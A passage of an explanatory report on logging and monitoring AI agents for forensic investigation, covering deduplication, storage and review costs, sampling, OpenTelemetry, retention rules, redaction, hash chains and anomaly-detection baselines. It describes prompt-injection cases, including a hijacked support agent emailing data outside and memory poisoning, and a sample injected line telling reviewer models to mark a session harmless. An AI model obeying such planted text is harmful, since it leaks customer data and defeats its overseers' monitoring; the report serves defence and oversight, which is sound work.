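Because so much of the data is repeated, Yu and colleagues built a small program that removes the repetition after the run, using content-addressed storage. For each long piece of text, the program computes a hash, a short code that is almost never the same for two different texts. It stores the text under that hash and replaces it in the log with a reference. If the same text appears again, the program finds the existing hash and adds another reference instead of storing a second copy. When reading the log, it puts the original text back.

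In 70 runs, this reduced storage by between 4.8 and 32.7 times. AutoGen had the largest proportional reduction, from 2.49 MB to 0.07 MB per task, because its event log and its snapshots contain the same messages. LangGraph's storage fell from 5.10 MB to 0.50 MB. Its checkpoints often differ slightly from one another, and an exact-match method has to store each variant separately. All 310 files passed the restoration checks, and every framework's reconstructability score stayed the same.

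Ordinary deduplication software might find almost nothing to remove. Yu and colleagues searched LangGraph's raw database file for repeated blocks and measured a duplication factor of 1.01, although the database held its content about twelve times over. The database splits long texts across small pages, so the copies no longer line up, and the message format changes some characters when it embeds one text in another. A deduplication program has to read the individual records before it can recognise the copies.

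General-purpose compression saves even more space. Yu and colleagues estimate that it could shrink LangGraph's 5.10 MB to about 0.04 MB. But nobody can read any part of the compressed data without unpacking all of it. That is no trouble for an investigator with one suspect session, but it becomes a nuisance for an analyst who wants to search a million sessions for one outside address.

If a log stores only the address of a public web page, an operator may be unable to recover what the agent read, because an attacker who hid an instruction in the page can remove it after the attack. Content-addressed storage keeps the text as the agent read it and stores identical text only once, so repeated readings take almost no extra space.

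Sharing blocks between logs makes it harder to delete data on request. If two sessions contain the same customer letter and the customer wants it removed from one of them, deleting that log's reference leaves the letter in the store, but deleting the letter damages the other log. The operator has to count the references to each block and delete the block when none remain. If the customer wants every copy gone, the operator must also find all the logs that refer to the letter. Accidental damage to one shared block can also leave a gap in many logs.

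A store that several customers share can also leak information between them. If two customers' logs contain the same hash, anyone who can see both logs knows that the customers hold the same text. Someone who can test whether a hash is in the store could work out the contents of a short or predictable document by guessing. If only the salary varies in a standard letter, for example, an attacker could hash the letter with every plausible salary and check which hash is already stored.

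Yu and colleagues' test program does not address these problems, but they recommend a separate store for each customer, and hashes mixed with a secret value where even revealing a match would be sensitive. Separate stores should keep the savings they measured, because their program removed repetition within individual runs. Sharing blocks between customers might save more, but an operator has no reason to accept that risk based on the measured results.

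### The bill for six months

At 10,000 tasks a day, LangGraph's default settings would produce 51 GB of data daily, according to Yu and colleagues. Keeping only the conversation history would reduce this to 3.1 GB without lowering the reconstructability score. After 180 days, the operator would have stored 9,180 GB with the default settings or 558 GB with only the conversation history.

Ordinary cloud storage is the cheapest place to put these files. Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* lists $0.022 per GB per month for each region when a customer keeps data in both Iowa and Oregon. The archive starts empty and grows daily, so storing one copy over the first 180 days costs the daily volume × $0.022 / 30 × (180 × 181 / 2). That comes to about $610 for the default logs and $37 for the history alone. A second copy in the other region would double both amounts.

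A log platform costs more, because it charges for taking the data in and preparing it for search. AWS's *Amazon CloudWatch* price page, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, uses $0.50 per GB in its examples for standard logs and $0.25 for a cheaper class for logs that people rarely consult. These are the results, with the 560 GB a day extrapolated from the production system as a heavy case:

| Data per day | Total after 180 days | File storage, one copy | Standard log ingestion | Cheaper log ingestion |
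|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 GB | 558 GB | $37 | $279 | $140 |
| 51 GB | 9,180 GB | $610 | $4,590 | $2,295 |
| 560 GB | 100,800 GB | $6,690 | $50,400 | $25,200 |

The ingestion figures do not account for a small free allowance or for storage on the platform, for which AWS charges $0.03 per GB of compressed logs per month. If the logs compress to a fifth of their size, as in one of AWS's examples, storage would add about $166 to the middle row.

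The two log classes roughly match the two uses of an agent log. AWS (2023) recommended the cheaper class for forensic analysis after the event and the standard class for real-time monitoring. An operator who wants logs only for investigations can therefore pay half the ingestion price, or use file storage and pay even less. *Understanding CloudWatch Costs*, an article on Amazon's support site AWS re:Post, recommends moving records to file storage if a business has to keep them for years.

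Archive classes of file storage are slower to read, and their billing rules can raise costs for an operator who has split logs into small blocks. According to AWS's *Amazon S3* price page, each file in its deepest archive class carries 40 KB of additional billable data. A 1 KB block stored as its own file would therefore be billed as 41 KB, which could cancel the savings from deduplication. Packing many blocks into one large file avoids this. AWS also charges for at least 180 days of storage in that class, so deleting a log before then saves nothing.

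Even at standard ingestion rates, LangGraph's default logs cost about a quarter of a cent per task. Few businesses whose agents can send email or approve payments would find that prohibitive. Cost is a more realistic objection in the heavy case, but much of that volume is probably repetition that an operator could remove. Yu and colleagues are more concerned about the obligations that come with retained data than about the price of storage. Having a model read the logs can also cost far more than storing them.

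### What sampling loses

Operators of large computer systems often save money by recording a random fraction of activity. In one of AWS's pricing examples for its tracing service, the customer records 10% of requests. Sampling works well for monitoring performance because the recorded requests will be much like the others. A 10% sample of agent sessions could also give a fair estimate of how often an agent normally calls each tool.

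Sampling is much worse for investigating an attack, which may have happened in a single session. If an operator keeps a random 10% of sessions, there is a 90% chance that the log of the hijacked support session no longer exists.

Memory poisoning makes the odds worse, because the investigator needs the logs of at least two sessions. If the operator keeps each session independently with a 10% chance, the chance of having both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. For an attack spread over three sessions, the chance of keeping all three is one in a thousand. For a 90% chance of keeping both sessions of a two-session attack, the operator would have to keep about 95% of all sessions, which would save only about 5% of the storage.

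If the agent acts on the poisoned memory in 20 sessions, there is an 88% chance that at least one of their logs survives. But there is still only a 10% chance of having the log of the session in which the attacker planted the memory, so the chance of having both is just under 9%. Keeping every session that sets off an alarm may preserve the one that did the damage, but the earlier session probably looked harmless, so it would still have only a 10% chance of being kept.

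An operator who has to sample could choose agents at random and keep all their sessions. If each agent has its own memory, this raises the chance of keeping both sessions from 1% to 10% for the same amount of storage, but in the other 90% of cases the investigator would have neither.

Removing repetition is a better way to save money than keeping only a fraction of the logs. Keeping a tenth of LangGraph's default logs would reduce the six-month standard ingestion bill from $4,590 to $459. Keeping only the conversation history would reduce it to $279 and still cover every session.

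## The cost of reading, keeping and protecting the logs

An operator with 10,000 sessions a day can store every conversation history for six months for a few hundred dollars at most. Having a model or a person read them costs far more. Keeping the full text also creates legal duties and security risks that the operator could mostly avoid by keeping only a list of tool names.

### What one full reading costs

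The history-only logs total 3.1 GB a day, or about 310 KB per session. Anthropic's *Pricing* puts an average 10 kB web page at about 2,500 tokens, which is four bytes per token. At that rate, a day's logs contain 775 million tokens and an average session 77,500. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for most production work, costs $2 per million input tokens, so reading all the logs once costs $1,550 a day, or about 16 cents a session. Reading 180 days of logs costs $279,000, while standard log ingestion for the same data costs $279 and one copy in file storage costs $37.

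The choice of model changes the bill more than anything else does:

| Model | Input price per million tokens | One reading of a day's logs | Same, at the batch discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $77.50 | $38.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $1,550 | $775 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $3,100 | $1,550 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $6,200 | $3,100 |

These figures assume plain-text logs and a model that reads each byte once. Four bytes per token is a rough average, and code or non-English text may need more tokens. The figures also leave out the reviewer's instructions and its answers, although a 300-token verdict on each session would add only $30 a day with Sonnet. Haiku's low price applies to prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, and longer ones cost five times as much per token. An operator could split a long log to stay under the limit, but a hidden instruction might then end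 up in one piece and the resulting tool call in another.

Repetition in the logs adds much more to the cost of reading them than to the cost of storing them. LangGraph's default logs, at 51 GB a day, would cost about $25,500 a day to read with Sonnet, mostly because they contain repeated copies of the same conversations. Even the history-only logs contain some repetition. In the test behind the 3.1 GB figure, Yu and colleagues had each agent open one document three times and two others once each. Showing the reviewer each document only once would cut about 120 KB from a 310 KB session and reduce the daily reading cost to roughly $950.

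The batch discount applies to asynchronous processing, which suits an investigation but not an operator who wants to stop an agent partway through a session. To do that, a model has to review the session after every step, with the earlier steps as context. If an average session has 20 equal steps, the reviewer would process about 814,000 tokens instead of 77,500, and the cost would rise from 16 cents to $1.63. Prompt caching, a discount for text that the model has recently processed, reduces this to about 27 cents if each step follows within five minutes of the last.

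Few measurements of real review costs have been published. METR's analysis of the OpenAI transcripts works out to about $300 in credits per transcript, but those transcripts were far longer than an ordinary support session, and METR's agents searched them for answers to many different questions. A single pass to check whether anything looks wrong is much cheaper than an investigation.

People are even slower. A session of 77,500 tokens is about 58,000 English words, which would take nearly four hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading every session in full would take almost 5,000 people working eight-hour days.

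### Reading in tiers

The usual way to limit the cost of reading logs is to do it in tiers, with a cheap filter for every session, a better model for the sessions it flags, and people for the few that still look suspicious. The example below assumes that a small model flags 2% of sessions, a larger one passes a tenth of those to an analyst, and the analyst spends 15 minutes on each at $60 an hour.

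| Tier | Sessions a day | Daily cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules applied to metadata | 10,000 | Close to nothing | Attacks made up of ordinary tool calls |
| Small model, full text | 10,000 | $77.50 | Subtle mismatches between the task and the actions |
| Larger model, full text | 200 | $31 | Evidence in other sessions; text written to mislead it |
| Analyst | 20 | $300 | Anything outside the passages the model points to |

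The total is about $410 a day, nearly three quarters of it for the analyst. At that price the operator can still have a model read the full text of every session, which matters because rules based on metadata would not flag the hijacked support session. A small model can serve as the filter only if its recall, the share of compromised sessions it flags, is high enough.

Misses add up from one tier to the next. If the filter catches 80% of compromised sessions, the larger model recognises 90% of those, and analysts confirm 95% of the ones that reach them, the system finds 68% overall. Better analysts can't recover sessions that the filter discarded. An operator can raise the first tier's recall by passing on any session that either the rules or the small model flags, but the later tiers then have more sessions to review.

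An operator can also check what the filter misses by sending a random sample of unflagged sessions to the larger model. Sending a hundred a day would cost $15.50. But if the filter missed one compromised session a day, the sample would include one only about every hundred days. Sampling would therefore reveal common problems that the filter misses much sooner than rare attacks.

Unlike ordinary log software, the model tiers are vulnerable to prompt injection, because the reviewer reads the same hostile text as the agent did. An attacker could add a line saying that the session is an authorised security test and that reviewers should mark it as harmless. The operator can limit the damage by giving the reviewer no tools and accepting only verdicts in a fixed format. A successful injection could then still produce the wrong verdict, but it couldn't send email or delete records.

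In fifteen minutes, an analyst can check the passages that a model has picked out but can't read the whole session, so the analyst is not a fully independent check on the model. Reading all 20 sessions in full, at four hours each, would take 80 hours and cost $4,800 a day, about three times as much as having Sonnet read everything.

### Matching one system's log to another's

Even a skilled reader of logs needs to know which records describe the same event. A purchasing agent might use a model from one company, a framework from another and a finance system from a third, each with its own log. The agent's log and the finance system's log each record a payment separately. Unless both records contain the same identifier, an investigator has to match them by account and time.

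Shared accounts make that unreliable. If the retailer's support agent handles 10,000 tickets spread evenly over a day, about seven sessions start every minute, all under the same service account. A mail log that records times to the nearest minute would leave the investigator with several candidate sessions for one email. If the outside system allows it, the operator can prevent this by generating a unique number for each tool call and having both systems record it.

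When an agent uses a person's account, the system it acts on logs the person's name whether the person or the agent acted. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a practitioner's guide, recommends recording the agent's identity, the permission it used and the scope of that permission with every action. The guide places this recording in the harness, the program that surrounds the model, because the harness assembles the model's input and handles every tool call. A gateway between the harness and the model provider can keep a second copy of the text, but it has no record of whose authority the agent acted under.

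Log formats differ too. A post on Vercel's community forum, *OpenTelemetry Gen AI Semantic Conventions Support*, complains that the company's AI software development kit stores the prompt under its own field name and packs the messages into one string, so outside monitoring tools need a custom adapter to extract the conversation. One adapter is fairly easy to write, but an organisation that uses several frameworks needs several adapters and has to update them when a framework changes its fields. Darinor suggests storing the version of the log format with each entry so that people can still interpret the entry months later.

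### What OpenTelemetry records by default

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that provides a common way to record what software is doing. Its semantic conventions are agreed field names, so tool calls from different frameworks are recorded with the same fields. The conventions for generative AI cover model calls, agent steps and tool use. If widely adopted, they would remove much of the need for adapters.

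Standard traces don't include the conversation by default. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists the number of output tokens as "Recommended" but the input and output messages as "Opt-In". A standard trace of the hijacked support session could therefore show how much text the model produced but include none of the text of the ticket or the email. An earlier version of the conventions, which CNCFStack hosts, stated that software "SHOULD NOT" capture user input or model output by default, partly because sending large amounts of text could slow the application down.

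A developer could easily overlook that prompts and completions aren't logged by default. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, one line of code switches on the instrumentation for OpenAI's Python library, but capturing this text requires a separate setting. A developer who adds only that line will see traces arriving and may assume the log is complete. TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI systems, defends the default on the grounds that prompts shouldn't count as ordinary diagnostic text. The default suits a company that wants to monitor speed and cost, but it leaves out the best evidence for investigating prompt injection.

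Coverage is also uneven. Greptime considers the OpenAI instrumentation the most mature and says community libraries cover Anthropic and others. TrueFoundry notes that some programming languages don't yet support the type of event that can carry message content, and that the conventions name the fields but don't provide the software to fill them in.

The agent-specific parts of OpenTelemetry's conventions may still change. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has the status "Development" and says that existing instrumentations should keep sending the older version by default until a user opts in to the new one. Two agents in the same company can therefore both follow OpenTelemetry but use different field names. Darinor advises using the conventions for model calls, which have settled enough to build on, and keeping agent identity, sessions and handoffs between agents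 in fields that the operator controls. Investigators need those fields to trace an instruction from one agent to another, which is where logs are hardest to join and the standard is weakest.

### How long the logs last

An operator that keeps no logs of its own may not be able to get them from the model provider. According to Darinor, OpenAI's published default is to keep API data for 30 days, and it keeps no copy for customers on zero-retention terms. Many businesses want those terms for good privacy reasons, but they then have to keep the logs themselves.

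Thirty days is short compared with the delays in the 2026 incidents. A log kept for 30 days would have expired 54 days before the US government learned of the Medicare intrusion. A provider's copy would also contain only what passed through the model, so it could show a request to send an email but not whether the mail server delivered it.

The EU's AI Act sets a longer minimum, for what it calls high-risk systems. These include AI for sensitive purposes that the Act lists in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in certain regulated products, which Annex I covers. Three articles deal with logs:

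- Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- Article 26 puts the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

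Many systems will be exempt for longer, because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply comes under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

The Act also sets few requirements for what the logs must contain. *Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires that the system be able to record events relevant to identifying risks, monitoring the product after its release and supervising its use. It lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, including the start and end of each use and the input data that led to a match. For other systems, it does not expressly require the full prompt or the text of every tool response, so a company could plausibly keep lawful logs for six months and still be unable to reconstruct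 a prompt injection.

The European Commission's *Article 26* applies the deployer's duty only to logs "under their control". If a model supplier holds the useful record and deletes it after 30 days, the deployer doesn't seem to have any duty under this article to get a copy first.

Under the GDPR, the EU's general data-protection law, a business may hold only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose and must delete it when that purpose ends. People can also ask for erasure, with exceptions that include legal duties to keep records. datenschutz notizen, a German data-protection site, calls the six-month minimum a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. This helps operators of high-risk systems, although the minimum in Articles 19 and 26 doesn't apply where data-protection law provides otherwise. The retailer's support agent probably isn't high-risk, so the retailer can't rely on that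 minimum and must justify keeping its customers' letters on security grounds.

A reasonable compromise is to keep different parts of the log for different periods. The retailer could delete message text after six months and keep tool names, times and session identifiers for longer. If an investigator discovered a poisoned memory in the eighth month, they could still find the session that stored it, but not the text that caused the agent to store it.

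### Passwords, personal data and redaction

A database of customer records usually has access rules for each table, but an agent log copies whatever the agent read into one place, where those rules no longer apply. At 10,000 sessions a day, six months of logs cover 1.8 million sessions and contain customers' addresses and complaints, internal documents, and any password that a tool returned by mistake. Someone who steals the logs may get more data than the agent could have reached in a single session, without needing prompt injection.

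The logs also contain every hostile instruction the agents have read. These instructions are harmless in storage, but they can compromise another agent if someone gives it the logs to debug or uses old sessions as examples for a new agent. Operators should therefore treat log text as untrusted, even though it comes from the company's own systems.

Redaction, which replaces sensitive text with a placeholder, lowers these risks but can destroy the evidence. In the support session, a filter that replaces every address with "[EMAIL]" would hide the fact that the email went to the outside address in the ticket. The log would then show only that the ticket contained an address and that an email was sent, which is true of many legitimate sessions.

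A better method is to replace each address with a code computed from the address and a secret key. The same address always produces the same code, so an investigator can still tell when two records contain the same address. An authorised person with the key can check whether a suspect address produces a given code, but recovering an unknown address requires a separate, protected lookup table. The operator can treat passwords the same way, so that an investigator can identify and replace a leaked password without the logs containing it in readable form.

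Redaction also prevents an exact rerun of the session, because the model may behave differently when given a placeholder instead of the original text. One solution is to keep a redacted copy for analysts and reviewing models, and an encrypted original that is opened only for an investigation. This preserves the evidence, but the duty to delete personal data still applies to the original.

Automatic redaction will miss secrets in a form it doesn't recognise. The agents at Hugging Face encrypted much of their traffic, so a filter relying on a plain search would, by noze's figures, have left about three quarters of the secrets in the log for anyone with the key to read. An attacker who encodes stolen data to get it past a security filter would often get it past the redaction filter too.

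Darinor suggests a cheaper compromise of keeping a hash of each model input but saving the full text only of the parts that are hard to recover later, such as retrieved documents and memory entries. This works as long as someone can find the remaining parts elsewhere, because a hash can confirm that a recovered document is the one the agent read but can't be used to reconstruct it.

### Hash chains and missing entries

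An attacker who reaches the log store may want to change the record as well as read it. In a hash chain, each entry's hash depends on the one before it:

*h*₁ = H(*e*₁), and *h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *e*ₙ) for every later entry

Here *e*ₙ is the text of entry *n*, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. Suppose the support session has four entries and the third contains the email to the outside address. If someone changes that address to a harmless one, *h*₃ no longer matches, and neither does *h*₄, which depends on it. With 32-byte hashes and 20 entries per session, the chain adds 6.4 MB a day to the 3.1 GB of history, or about 0.2%.

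The hash chain alone doesn't stop someone who can rewrite the whole log, because that person can recalculate every hash after the change. To catch this, the operator regularly sends the latest hash to an outside party. The hashes in a rewritten log then won't match the ones held outside. If the operator sends a hash every hour, an attacker can still rewrite or delete up to the last hour of entries without detection.

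arksher, in *Can You Prove Your Log Wasn’t Edited?*, reports looking at several agent platforms and finding none that could show whether someone had altered a record. He doesn't name the platforms, and he discloses that he builds a tool to close this gap, so the finding is a reason to ask one's own supplier and not a measure of the market. He also argues that the AI Act's logging rules effectively require this kind of proof. The text of Article 12 doesn't mention it.

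Checking one entry in a simple hash chain means recalculating every hash since the last trusted checkpoint. Crosby and Wallach, whose 2009 paper arksher cites, arranged the hashes in a tree instead, so a proof needs only about 25 hashes for a log of 36 million entries (six months' worth at 20 per session). An operator can then show an outsider that one session is authentic without handing over everyone else's data.

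Operators need to plan for deletion, because removing an entry would break a chain built directly on the text. They can encrypt each session with its own key and build the chain from the encrypted entries. Destroying a session's key then makes that session permanently unreadable, while the chain can still be verified.

Darinor adds a simpler protection by giving the harness permission only to append to the log. Reviewers read it through a separate account, and none of the agent's tools can reach the store. An attacker who takes over the harness could write false entries from that point on, but could not erase the earlier ones, including the hostile instruction that started the attack.

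None of this reveals an event that the harness never recorded. AgentTrace's design allows the agent to keep running when logging fails. If that happens, the next entry links to the last one written and the chain still verifies. Only a record from another system can reveal the gap. The retailer could compare the number of emails in the agents' logs with the number that the mail server accepted from their account. If the server accepted 10,003 emails and the logs contain 10,000, three emails need explaining.

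## How a behavioural baseline works and why rare attacks yield mostly false alarms

Comparing email counts can reveal missing log entries, but not which of the retailer's 10,000 daily sessions served an attacker. A behavioural baseline is meant to find those sessions without advance knowledge of what the attack looks like. Security researchers have used this idea since the 1980s. One of its main weaknesses follows from simple arithmetic, which makes most alarms false when attacks are rare.

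### Building the profile

The operator first chooses features, the properties of a session that the profile will describe. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* includes how often the agent chooses each tool, how many rounds of reasoning it goes through and how often it hands a task to a person. *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) adds the cost per task, the agent's usual hours and how concentrated its payments are among a few recipients. Sharif submitted this draft monitoring framework to the internet standards body IETF as an individual, and it has no official standing.

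The next step is to collect logs of normal work for two to four weeks, as AWS recommends. That gives the retailer 140,000 to 280,000 sessions, but an agent that runs ten times a day would produce only 140 to 280. Two weeks of logs may also miss work that happens once a month, such as closing the accounts.

These logs can come from live use or from tests. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, used both sources for ordinary programs. Live logs reflect real work, but if an attack happens during the collection period, it becomes part of the profile. Test sessions avoid this problem but contain only the tasks someone thought to include.

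The operator then fits the profile, which can be as simple as an average and a standard deviation for each feature. Software scores each new session against the profile, giving higher scores to more unusual behaviour. Finally, the operator scores some benign sessions that were not used to build the profile and picks a threshold above which a session sets off an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless sessions.

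### Scoring the support agent

A profile of the support agent could describe the order in which it uses its three tools. For each tool, the operator counts what the agent did next in the baseline logs. If the agent read a ticket 1,000 times and then looked up a customer on 800 of those occasions, the probability of going from ticket to lookup is 0.80. The full table might look like this:

| Current step | Next: ticket | Next: lookup | Next: email | Next: finish |
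|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ticket | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Lookup | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Email | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 |

Each row adds up to 1. The score for a session with *n* transitions is the average negative logarithm of their probabilities:

score = −(1/*n*) × [ln *P*₁ + ln *P*₂ + … + ln *P*ₙ]

The less likely a transition is, the more it adds to the score. A transition that never occurred in the baseline would have a probability of zero and an infinite score, so profiles usually give it a small probability instead.

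In a typical session, the agent reads a ticket, looks up the customer, sends an email and finishes. These four steps have probabilities of 0.97, 0.80, 0.96 and 0.97. Their negative logarithms are 0.030, 0.223, 0.041 and 0.030, which add up to 0.325 and average 0.08.

In an unusual session, the agent reads a ticket, looks up four customers in a row, sends an email and finishes. The three added lookup-to-lookup transitions each have a probability of 0.02 and a negative logarithm of 3.912, which raises the total to 12.06 over seven transitions, an average of 1.72. The agent might be collecting customer records for an attacker, or it might be helping a customer who has opened four accounts.

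Under this table, about 89% of sessions take either the typical route or a shorter one that skips the lookup and scores 0.59. A threshold of 0.7 would let both routes through and flag the remaining 11% of sessions. Raising it to 1.0 would reduce false alarms to about 6% of benign sessions and still catch the session with four lookups, but it would miss an attacker's session with only two, which scores 0.85. The hijacked support session took the typical route, so it scores 0.08, the lowest possible score.

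A single odd step in a long session may also barely change the average. If 100 ordinary transitions score 0.08 on average and one more has a probability of 0.01, the session scores about 0.12, far below the score of the harmless session without a lookup. An operator can reduce this problem by scoring short stretches of a session separately, but that gives harmless sessions more chances to set off a false alarm.

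A table like this uses only the latest step to predict the next one, so it gives an email after a lookup the same probability whether or not the agent has ever read a ticket. *TraceAegis* (2025), a paper on anomaly detection for agents, instead defines an agent's behaviour as a policy that maps the whole history of interactions to the next action. A table based on longer histories would distinguish these two cases, but each exact history is rarer, so the operator needs far more logs to estimate the probability of each next step.

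*SafetyDrift* (2026) describes a small table that keeps some of the history. Its rows are five levels of risk, from safe to violated, which depend partly on how much data the agent has been exposed to so far. Its probabilities are estimated from 2,375 transitions in 285 agent runs. An agent at the safe level had a 54% chance of staying there at the next step, and one at the mild level had a 13% chance of going straight to a violation. These runs needed risk labels, whereas an ordinary baseline needs only normal sessions.

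### From user profiles to system calls

The support agent's table is a small version of a method that Dorothy Denning described in 1987 in *An Intrusion-Detection Model*. She proposed that someone exploiting a computer's weaknesses would use it abnormally, so software could detect break-ins by comparing audit records with profiles of normal use. Her statistical options included fixed limits, averages with standard deviations and tables of transitions between events. SC Media's four alarm conditions for agents also use limits and standard deviations. It was still an open question whether Denning's general framework could separate break-ins from other unusual activity.

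Many early systems profiled people, whose habits change. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, profiled programs instead. They recorded system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, such as to open or read a file. Their software moved a short window along the sequence of calls and noted which calls followed which, and at what distance. When it checked a new sequence, it counted the pairs of calls that had not occurred at that distance before. In their example, changing one call in a sequence of eight produces four mismatches out of a possible 18, or 22%.

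The main test was on sendmail, a widely used mail program. The team sent it 112 artificial messages that covered as many normal variations as possible. These produced more than 1.5 million system calls, but with a window of six calls the database had only about 1,500 entries. When the team compared other programs with this database, about 5% to 32% of the pairs did not match. In successful attacks on sendmail, between 0.3% and 4.2% did not match.

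These results showed that a compact profile could expose real attacks on a complex program, but not how many false alarms it would raise in daily use. Normal messages produced no mismatches because Forrest and colleagues had added every new normal pattern to the database. They also set no alarm threshold. When they tested a harmless fault, in which two accounts forwarded mail to each other in a loop, 1.8% of its pairs did not match. Any threshold low enough to catch the attack with 0.3% mismatched pairs would also have flagged this fault.

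The method is easy to apply to agents by replacing system calls with tool calls, but the reason it worked carries over much less well. Forrest and colleagues expected short sequences to be stable because most programs have fixed code that makes system calls at fixed places. In an agent, only the program around the model is fixed, and the model chooses the next tool at each step. An agent may therefore behave more like the users whom earlier researchers profiled than like a program such as sendmail. Forrest and colleagues also expected to miss an intruder who used another person's account, which resembles an attacker acting through a trusted agent.

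### How many alarms are real

Even if a profile separates normal and compromised sessions well, most alarms can be false. The share that are real depends on the detector's recall, *r*, its false-positive rate, *f* (the share of benign sessions it flags), and prevalence, *p* (the share of all sessions that are compromised).

Out of *N* sessions, *Np* are compromised and the detector flags *Npr* of them. The other *N*(1 − *p*) are benign, and it flags *N*(1 − *p*)*f* of those. The positive predictive value, or PPV, is the number of true alarms divided by the number of all alarms. *N* cancels out:

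PPV = *pr* / [*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Suppose that 100 of the retailer's 10,000 daily sessions are compromised, and that the detector has 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. It flags 95 of the compromised sessions and 495 of the 9,900 benign ones. Of 590 alarms, 95 are real, or 16%. These are the results for other levels of prevalence, with the same detector:

| Prevalence | Compromised sessions | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are real | False-positive rate at which half would be real |
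|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 475 | 475 | 50% | 5% |
| 1% | 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% | 0.96% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9.5 | 499.5 | 1.9% | 0.095% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.95 | 499.95 | 0.19% | 0.0095% |

At 0.1% prevalence, only about one alarm in 54 is real. If an analyst spends 15 minutes on each alarm, a day's alarms take 127 hours to review. That is full-time work for 16 people, who would find nine or ten compromised sessions. Raising recall from 95% to 100% would only increase the share of real alarms from 1.9% to 2.0%, while halving the false-positive rate would almost double it, to 3.7%.

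A prevalence of 1%, or 100 hijacked sessions a day, would be an emergency for a business, so it is probably too high for ordinary days. But prevalence can jump during an attack. If someone sends the retailer many poisoned tickets and they hijack 500 sessions, half of that day's alarms will be real. The same detector is therefore much more useful against a mass attack than against a single targeted one.

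*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this reasoning to a small computer network, assumed to produce a million audit records a day and suffer two intrusions, each affecting ten records. A detector with perfect recall would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering recall to 70% would reduce that share only to 58%, but keeping perfect recall and raising the false-positive rate to one in 1,000 would reduce it to about 2%.

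Axelsson then compared this requirement with published test results. The anomaly detectors he found had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. Some other detectors came close to the requirement, including some that looked for known attacks. He had very few tests to work with, and he assumed the intrusion rate. He established that when attacks are rare, false alarms limit a detector's usefulness more than missed attacks do.

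His figures don't transfer directly to agents because he counted groups of audit records, not sessions. If software checks each of a session's 20 steps separately, with a 1% false-positive rate per step and independent errors, it will flag about 18% of benign sessions (1 − 0.99²⁰). Operators therefore can't interpret a supplier's claim of "1% false positives" without knowing what unit the rate applies to.

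False alarms can also make operators stop trusting a system. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but from research on operators of power stations and other plants, he concluded that most operators would lose all faith in a system by the time half of its alarms were false. AWS warns about alert fatigue in agent monitoring and recommends escalating security anomalies immediately and sending less urgent ones to other queues. However, someone or something has to decide which anomalies concern security, and for many sessions this would require reading the log.

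### What to do with weak alarms

A detector with many false alarms can still make a good first filter. At 0.1% prevalence, an alarm raises the probability that a session is compromised from 0.1% to 1.9%. Having Claude Sonnet 5.5 read all 509 flagged sessions would cost about $80 a day, at roughly 16 cents a session. If it correctly flagged 90% of the compromised sessions and wrongly flagged 5% of the benign ones, analysts would receive about 34 sessions a day, a quarter of them compromised. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the two detectors make unrelated errors, whereas an unusual but harmless task may trigger both.

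Another option is to wait for more evidence before responding to an alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies to address the same problem, since acting on every alarm is expensive when the proportion of hackers is low. Waiting could suit an agent that runs for days and sets off several alarms. For the support agent, a single email completes the theft, so the data would be gone before a second alarm.

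In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Sommer and Paxson examined why working network intrusion detection systems rarely used machine learning, despite many academic papers on it. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding new kinds of attack. They also argued that errors do far more harm in security than in, say, product recommendations, that normal network traffic varies enormously, and that researchers lacked good public data for testing. The paper analysed the field and did not measure a new detector.

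Sommer and Paxson also criticised what they called the semantic gap. A detector can report that activity is unusual, but the operator needs to know what the activity means. An analyst can't tell from the support agent's score of 1.72 why it looked up four customers. If the log contains the ticket, the analyst can find the reason there. This gives agent operators an advantage over people who have only network records, but they lose it if they keep only tool names.

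### Why agents are harder to profile than programs

Open-ended tasks make an agent's behaviour harder to baseline. The support agent has three tools and one kind of job, but an office assistant might book travel in the morning and search old contracts in the afternoon. A new task produces new sequences of tool calls even when nothing is wrong. Some tools are also so general that their names reveal little. A coding agent may use one tool to run any command, so its transition table could consist almost entirely of that tool following itself. Any difference between a harmless session and a harmful one would then be in the arguments.

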